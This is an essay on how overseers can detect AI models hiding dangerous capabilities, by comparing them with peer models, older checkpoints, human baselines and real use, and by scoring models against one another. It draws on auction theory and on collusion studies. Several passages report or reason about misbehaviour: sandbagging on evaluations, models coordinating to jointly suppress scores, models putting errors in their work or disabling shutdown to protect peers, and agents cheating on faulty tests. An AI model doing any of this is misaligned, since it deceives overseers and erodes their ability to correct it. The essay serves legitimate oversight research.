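Choosing peers from other companies doesn't ensure that they're independent. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two strong models from different companies were more closely correlated than two weak ones from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting companies or model families may overstate diversity, and recommends measuring how the models behave.

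An overseer can't distinguish shared ability from shared concealment by behavior alone. Under a ratchet, the overseer gives a model's own score less weight in estimating its ability when the peers' abilities are correlated with the model's, and more weight when their temporary shocks are. A software fault is a temporary shock because repairing the software removes it, and an overseer can look for one by repeating the test with different software. Concealment may persist through every repetition, so it looks like a lack of ability. An overseer who sees the peers' scores move together may conclude that their abilities are correlated, and rely on the peers more when they are least trustworthy.

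The yardstick can still discourage hiding despite this mistake, because a model gains little by hiding even when all its peers hide too. But a habit that models inherited from shared training data doesn't depend on what each model gains from it. Models might also settle on similar answers without communicating. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that models' choices were more alike than people's even when nothing rewarded agreement.

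### Anchors that do not share the concealment

An overseer can guard against correlated concealment with an anchor, meaning a comparison that the concealment does not affect. Anchors are usually less precise than peers, so an overseer can easily ignore them by mistake. Suppose ten peers each hide 20 points and average 60, while an anchor predicts 80 with a standard error of 10. If the overseer assumes that the peers' errors are independent, the calculated standard error of their average is 1.6. The standard method of combining estimates weights each in proportion to 1 ÷ variance, so the anchor gets a weight of about 2 percent and the expected score is 60.5.

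If the overseer allows for a correlation of 0.5, the anchor's weight rises to only 12 percent and the expected score to only 62.4. The overseer should therefore compare the anchor with the peers before combining them. A 20-point gap between them is about two standard errors, which is enough to justify investigating the whole group.

**Older and weaker models.** A model that can't recognize a test or plan around it is unlikely to sandbag strategically, though it may have inherited a habit of underperforming. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. Combining six leading models with five small ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. This evidence concerns errors in judging answers, so it supports using weaker models as anchors only by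 analogy. The main drawback of weaker models, as with any estimate from older models, is that a stronger successor can hide some ability and still match them.

**Human baselines.** Human results can show how hard a question is without relying on models that may be concealing what they can do. If every model fails biology questions that students find easy but passes equally easy chemistry questions, the overseer has a reason to look further. This pattern isn't proof of concealment, because models struggle with some tasks that people find easy. People's errors also resemble those of models in some ways. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were too optimistic or pessimistic about much the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, though this figure is based on only five subject categories.

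**Models trained on separate data.** An overseer could train a model without text about AI tests and compare it with ordinary models of the same size. *Alignment Pretraining* describes one such filtered model, trained after about 9 percent of the main training text was removed. It still chose misbehavior in 31 percent of cases, so filtering weakened the tendency without eliminating it. Each model in the paper took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, and a leading model would need far more. Small filtered models are practical to train, but they may lack the dangerous abilities the overseer is looking for.

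Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and an early one may predate the concealment. It has much the same data and design as the finished model, so it is a very close peer. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, very early checkpoints could hardly acquire a preference from a teacher, while later ones could. An overseer could track scores across checkpoints and investigate if biology scores stopped rising while chemistry scores continued to rise. This method would miss concealment that developed together with the ability. Early checkpoints are also less capable and worse at following instructions, so their low scores are hard to interpret.

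**Results from real use.** A model that fails a hacking test but regularly finds serious security flaws for customers has shown the ability that the test missed. Even one success is enough to show this, without comparing the model's score to any other's. Real use is most informative about abilities with legitimate uses, such as programming and security research. It is much less informative about making a biological weapon, since no honest customer asks for one, and an overseer would have to rely on related work such as planning vaccine experiments. Developers hold most of the records, so outside overseers would need access to them and a way to protect customers' privacy. No published study appears to have tested how well real use reveals abilities that a group of models hides in evaluations.

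## Can models be scored against one another's reports, and what if they coordinate?

Anchors help an overseer estimate what a model can do, but they give the model no reason to show it. Peer scoring is meant to supply a reason by rewarding an agent's report according to how well it fits other agents' reports. A lie can then lower the agent's reward even when nobody can check the truth directly.

### Payments that depend on a rival's bid

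The idea has roots in auction theory. A bidder who would pay up to $25 for a painting hopes to get it for less, and whatever the bidder saves is information rent. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, studied auctions in which bidders have information about one another that the seller lacks. They worked out exactly when a well-chosen auction earns the seller as much, on average, as the seller could earn by knowing what each bidder would pay.

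Suppose two collectors each value a painting at either $25 or $10, with an 80 percent chance that their values match. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, so neither can gain by bidding anything other than their true value. If the values are equal, the winner pays full value and gains nothing. A collector who values the painting at $25 gains $15 when the rival values it at $10. That happens 20 percent of the time, so their average gain, or rent, is $3.

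The seller can take this back with an entry fee that depends on the rival's bid. Each collector pays $4 if the rival bids $25 and receives $1 if the rival bids $10.

| Collector's value | Chance that rival bids $25 | Chance that rival bids $10 | Average fee | Average gain in the auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 80% | 20% | $3 | $3 |
| $10 | 20% | 80% | $0 | $0 |

On average, the fee equals what each collector would gain. A collector can't reduce it by bidding differently, just as a firm in Shleifer's model can't change its own price.

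A weaker correlation requires larger sums, as in Faure-Grimaud and Reiche's scheme for regulated firms. If the chance of equal values were 51 percent, the fee would be about $187 for a painting worth at most $25. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites an earlier proof that the result fails if bidders dislike risk or if there is a cap on what they can lose (limited liability).

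The scheme also fails if a collector's own value doesn't affect what the collector expects the rival to bid. If collectors of both kinds think there is a 50 percent chance that the rival will bid $25, any fee based on that bid costs them the same on average, so it can't take $3 from one and nothing from the other. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) showed that full extraction depends on whether bidders' beliefs about one another reveal their own preferences.

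### Peer scoring for AI agents

Testing a single AI agent sometimes achieves nothing. But Bergemann and colleagues state in Proposition 7 that an overseer with two or more agents can obtain any pattern of behavior the agents are able to carry out, provided that agents of different types have different beliefs about their peers. An agent's type includes its capability, aims and beliefs.

The scheme has four steps:

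1. Each agent reports its type.
2. The overseer looks up what an agent of that type would believe about the other agents, and treats those beliefs as a forecast of their reports.
3. The overseer scores the forecast against the reports that the other agents actually make, and tells each agent what to do.
4. An agent that obeys receives a multiple of its score, minus whatever benefit its reported type would get from the action. An agent that disobeys receives an unlimited penalty.

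In symbols, let *b* be the set of probabilities that goes with the reported type. Then

score = 2 × *b*(peers' actual reports) − sum of all *b*²,

reward = Λ × score − benefit of the action to the reported type.

A forecaster maximizes its expected value of this quadratic score by reporting honestly. If an agent's real beliefs are β and it reports a type with beliefs *b*, its expected score falls by the sum of (β − *b*)². Every lie therefore lowers the expected score as long as no two types share the same beliefs, which the paper calls the separation condition. The overseer then chooses a Λ large enough for that loss to exceed anything an agent could gain by lying.

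The paper illustrates this with two agents and two types, H and L. To make it concrete, suppose each agent decides whether to proceed with a job. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad. In good conditions, both agents are type H. In bad conditions, one of them, chosen at random, is type L. The overseer wants both agents to proceed in good conditions and neither to proceed in bad ones, but each agent would rather always proceed.

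An agent of type H assigns a probability of 2/3 to its peer also being H, while an agent of type L is certain that its peer is H. Putting these beliefs into the formula gives the following scores.

| Own report | Score if peer reports H | Score if peer reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If its peer is honest, a type H agent expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from telling the truth and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 from lying. A type L agent expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. Lying lowers either type's expected payoff by 2/9, so both types report honestly. The overseer tells the agents to proceed only when both report H. The reward cancels the benefit of proceeding, so neither agent has a reason to disobey.

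### Do the assumptions hold for AI models?

Bergemann and colleagues regard rewards for AI agents as free and unlimited, because increasing a reward need not cost any money. That would remove the main obstacle in auctions. But a larger reward helps only if the model's behavior responds to it in proportion. The required multiplier, Λ, can also be very large. If a lie could gain an agent up to 10 points and lowers its score by 2/9 of a point, Λ must be at least 45. If two types' beliefs differ by only one percentage point on each of two outcomes, Λ must be at least 50,000. After training, the overseer mostly controls the model's permissions, and the largest penalty it can impose with them is to remove them all.

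The overseer must also know what each type believes about its peers. In the example, it can calculate this from the probability of each combination of types, but nobody has those probabilities for a new commercial model. If strong and weak versions of a model had the same expectations about rival models, peer scoring could not tell them apart, just as the seller can't separate two collectors who expect the same of their rival. The guarantee also covers only types the overseer considered possible in advance, so it excludes a model with an ability nobody had thought of. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark and suggest it might motivate schemes that depend less on such details.

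A third assumption, that every agent can make every report, is less of a problem. If agents cannot tell some lies, the overseer has fewer to deter.

### An experiment with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, avoided the need to know models' beliefs by using another language model, the expert, to estimate how answers are related. The expert first predicts one model's answer to a question without help. It then predicts the same answer after reading a second model's answer, and the second model's score depends on how much that helped:

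score = ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading).

The second model scores 0.69 if its answer raises the probability from 20 to 40 percent, and -0.69 if its answer lowers it from 20 to 10 percent. Every model takes a turn in each position, and the expert never sees the correct answer.

To test the method as a training signal, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to favor the answer in each pair with the higher peer score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and the model in training had 8 billion. Having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers' quality directly worked less well.

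A weak expert can even be an advantage. It must rely on another model's answer more than an expert that could solve the problem alone, so a misleading answer does more damage to its prediction and earns a lower score. Peer scores still distinguished honest models from deceptive ones when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size, whereas direct judging did worse than random guessing when deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

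A model's score on a single question is weak evidence of whether it is being deceptive. Across different pairings of experts and models, the honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on between 44 and 81 percent of questions. Peer scores rose with accuracy in mathematics, physics and biology, but they were almost unrelated to accuracy in the humanities and fell as accuracy rose in general knowledge.

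The method should also discourage a model from pretending to know less than it does, because an uninformative answer helps the expert less. Larger models did earn higher scores. But Qiu and colleagues tested the method on answers meant to deceive, not on deliberate failure in dangerous-capability tests, so applying it to sandbagging is an extrapolation.

The researchers also varied the number of deceivers in a group of four. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but deceivers scored better once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest models still did better when half the group was deceptive, and the results were mixed when three of the four were. The deceivers had been instructed to deceive but had not planned together, so better-coordinated models might do more damage.

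### A false report that everyone shares

The theorems of Qiu and colleagues, like Proposition 7, show that an agent can't gain by lying alone, but they don't rule out agents gaining by lying together.

In the example with types H and L, suppose both agents agree to report H every time. Each then scores 7/9 per round, compared with an average of 2/3 if both are honest. The overseer always tells them to proceed, which is wrong half the time. These figures follow from the scoring formula, but Bergemann and colleagues don't discuss this case.

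The agreement is fragile if the agents meet only once. An agent whose peer is sure to report H can score 1 by reporting L, so it does better by breaking ranks. If they meet repeatedly, the peer can respond by ending the agreement. Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, give the standard condition for such an agreement to last:

weight on the next round > (*D* − *C*) ÷ (*D* − *N*).

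*C* is the payoff from colluding, *D* is the payoff from breaking the agreement once, and *N* is the payoff in each round after the agreement has collapsed. A weight of 0.9 means that a payoff in the next round counts for 90 percent as much as the same payoff now. In the example, the right side is (1 − 7/9) ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 2/3, so collusion can last if the agents give the next round a weight of more than two-thirds.

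### Collusion among regulated firms

Economists have studied collusion in regulation for decades, and Shleifer named it as an important limitation of his scheme. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) analyzes a government that must decide how much of a public good, such as a park, to provide, and asks two people how much they value it. If they don't collude, the government can use the correlation between their valuations to learn the truth at no cost, as in an auction. But an earlier version, Laffont and Martimort (1998), points out that a scheme that leaves people with nothing gives them a strong reason to coordinate against it.

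In their model, a go-between coordinates the two people's reports and arranges payments between them. The government can still prevent collusion, but it generally has to leave some rent to people who value the park highly, and it often builds a smaller park. When the two values are almost perfectly correlated, the outcome is nearly ideal again, because the government can refuse to build whenever the reports differ. This breaks up the collusion and rarely affects honest people.

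Tangerås (2002), in *Collusion-proof yardstick competition*, applied similar reasoning to firms that must make their agreement before they learn their costs and cannot communicate afterwards. Collusion then harms society only if the firms can commit to paying one another. In an earlier version of the paper, Tangerås found that such collusion still harms society even when the firms' costs are almost perfectly correlated, unlike in Laffont and Martimort's model.

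AI models in separate tests are somewhat like these firms. They can't talk during the test, though they might share a plan from training. It is hard to see how one model would pay another to cooperate, but models with the same aim would not need payment.

### Two experiments on collusion

Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004), in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, found more collusion under the rule that rewarded defecting more, contrary to what regulators might expect. Pairs of students at Tilburg University played local monopolies for 50 rounds. Each chose a cost level, and higher costs brought the manager private benefits, such as an easier life. For 16 pairs, a firm's price could be no higher than the other firm's cost, as in Shleifer's scheme. For 13 pairs, the limit was the average of both firms' costs, so a firm's own cost counted for half.

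| Limit on price | Payoff without collusion (*N*) | Payoff from colluding (*C*) | Payoff from breaking ranks (*D*) | Weight on next round needed for collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other firm's cost | 144 | 400 | 544 | 0.36 |
| Average of both costs | 353 | 400 | 441 | 0.47 |

Under Shleifer's rule, a firm that stops colluding gains 144 points once but loses 256 in every later round, because the collusion ends. Under the average, it gains only 41 points once and loses only 47 in each later round. Shleifer's rule leaves honest firms with so little that they have much more to gain from colluding than under the average.

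Accordingly, pairs colluded perfectly in an average of 27 of the 50 rounds under Shleifer's rule, compared with 11 under the averaging rule. Total benefits to customers and firms reached 76 percent of the maximum under Shleifer's rule and 88 percent under the averaging rule. Without collusion, theory predicts 100 and 91 percent. Potters and colleagues suggest that signals may also have been clearer under Shleifer's rule, because choosing a high cost could only be a favor to the other player, whereas under the averaging rule it also raised the player's own price.

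Dijkstra and colleagues let participants chat before each round and tested four yardsticks. In the first part of their experiment, two firms supplied the market, one twice as large as the other. The best price for customers was close to 1, and full collusion led to a price of 12.

| Basis of the price | Average price | Rounds with full collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Other firm's cost | 9.80 | 56% |
| Average cost, weighted by size | 10.76 | 43% |
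| Simple average cost | 10.99 | 71% |
| Lowest cost in the group | 11.65 | 92% |

The lowest-cost yardstick worked worst, although it sounds the most demanding. Under that rule, a firm that cuts its cost lowers its own price by the same amount, so it gains nothing by ceasing to collude.

A second part compared Shleifer's rule with the size-weighted average in groups of two and three firms. Firms colluded fully in 53 percent of rounds under both rules. Prices were slightly lower under Shleifer's rule, though the evidence for a difference was weak. The advantage came mainly from rounds without full collusion, when the average price was 7.29 under Shleifer's rule and 8.61 under the size-weighted average. In pairs of equal firms, which resemble those in the earlier experiment, prices were slightly but not significantly higher under Shleifer's rule. Potters and colleagues' finding may therefore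 depend on having just two identical firms.

AI models would probably find collusion easier to maintain than these players did, because they have less to gain by breaking an agreement. A firm that breaks one by cutting its costs keeps the saving, but if a model's safeguards depend only on its peers' scores, it gains nothing by revealing a dangerous ability, while its peers face tighter safeguards. *D* then equals *C*, the right side of the condition falls to zero, and an agreement to hold back could last even if the models gave very little weight to later rounds. If the overseer sets everyone's safeguards by the highest score in the group, the first model to reveal an ability also faces tighter safeguards itself. This is an inference from the economic theory, and no experiment with AI models has tested it.

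### What would models need in order to coordinate?

The players in Potters and colleagues' study coordinated by reacting to each other's past choices, so models might not need to exchange messages. They would need a way to learn what other models had done, such as published scores that enter their training data. They would also need memory of earlier rounds, or training that carried the effects of those rounds forward. Otherwise, a model could not respond to a peer that stopped coordinating.

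Models that cared about one another's fate could coordinate without threats or payments. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, reports that eight leading models sometimes acted, without being asked, to protect another model from shutdown. In some cases they deliberately put errors in their work or disabled the shutdown process. The behavior was stronger when the other model had been cooperative in the past.

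A later replication with five of the models found the same general pattern, though some rates differed considerably. It also raised doubts about whether loyalty among AI models explains the pattern. Models protected a human employee who might lose their job about as much as they protected another AI system, which suggests a general reluctance to harm colleagues. Longer reasoning before acting strengthened the effect in some models and weakened it in others.

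Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a separate experiment in which four models faced decisions about shutdown. Two of them became much more likely to protect themselves when a peer was part of the situation. Some models overrode the decision, some refused to take part, and some complied fully.

If models do tend to protect their peers, a yardstick could give them a reason to sandbag that ordinary testing does not. One model's high score would lead to tighter safeguards on other models, so a model might deliberately score low to protect them.

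**An expectation of choosing alike.** Two copies of a model that receive the same prompt will often do the same thing. A model that takes this into account might treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. In Potters and colleagues' game under Shleifer's rule, suppose each firm can only collude, with a cost of 20, or break ranks, with a cost of 8. Both earn 400 if they collude and 256 if they break ranks. If only one breaks ranks, it earns 544 and the other earns 40. A player who thinks that the other will make the same choice with probability *p* expects

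colluding: 400*p* + 40(1 − *p*),

breaking ranks: 256*p* + 544(1 − *p*).

Colluding looks better if *p* is above about 78 percent, even if the players meet only once and never communicate. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Critics object that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so each player does better by not colluding, whatever the other does. It is unknown whether AI models reason this way about their test scores, but the possibility is another reason to avoid comparing a model mainly with its own copies and close relatives.

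Bad behavior can also spread by imitation, without a common plan. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In one model's runs, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94 percent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, while 4 percent did after seeing only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat, about a third of the agents who saw a teammate cheat then cheated themselves.

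Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, following the rule in every case and reporting the faulty test. Vaid suggests two explanations for the spread. Agents may have taken the accepted cheat as permission, and it also showed them a solution that worked. Neither explanation requires the agents to share a goal or make an agreement.

The peer-preservation experiments concern shutdown, and Vaid's study concerns agents that cheated to make their own work pass. Both make coordination more plausible, but neither shows models jointly holding down their capability scores. A model that copies a teammate's cheat may still try its best on a biology test.

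### Making coordination harder

Overseers can test models separately, without shared files, messages or records of earlier tests. Vaid's results offer some support for this. When agents started a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. Separation would not prevent coordination that began in training, and it would be incomplete if overseers published detailed scores soon after each test.

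An overseer could also keep a model's peers secret until after the test. Suppose 8 of 20 possible peers are hiding the same ability, and the overseer picks three at random. The chance that all three are hiding it is only 5 percent, but the chance that at least two are, which is enough to mislead a median, is 34 percent. Secrecy therefore works better if the overseer investigates disagreement than if the overseer relies on the median. Secrecy may also interfere with peer scoring, which requires each type to have distinct expectations about its peers. A model that isn't told who its peers are may not have such expectations. Developers should learn afterwards which models the overseer used, so that they can challenge an unfair comparison.

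A shared lie is harder to maintain when the models differ. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with a large and diverse enough pool of models and experts, a model can do little better than be honest if the others are honest, even when the models have different beliefs. Differences can also discourage collusion among firms. Dijkstra and colleagues studied groups of three firms under Shleifer's rule. Firms of equal size colluded fully in 63 percent of rounds, compared with 26 percent when one firm was twice the size of each of the others.

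An overseer could also make use of models with opposed aims. Bergemann and colleagues describe two agents whose biases pull in opposite directions. If each agent's reward depends on the difference between their actions, the overseer can bring both actions as close as it likes to the right one without knowing either bias. But the overseer must know how the two biases are related, which would be hard to establish for real models.

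Finally, an overseer could reward models for abandoning collusion. In Potters and colleagues' game, if the payoff for doing so rose from 544 to 1,000, the weight players must put on the next round for collusion to hold would rise from 0.36 to 0.70. Honest agents can also deter others from cheating by warning them. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated when an honest agent had posted a warning, and 2 when there were two warnings.

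A suitable reward is hard to find. Loosening safeguards would defeat the purpose, since the model has just shown a dangerous ability. A developer could receive a faster review or public credit for disclosing what its model can do. A training reward would be easy to give the model, but rewarding high scores on dangerous tasks might strengthen the ability that worries the overseer. Rewarding full effort on harmless tests would avoid that risk, but a model that hides only its dangerous abilities would already do well on them.
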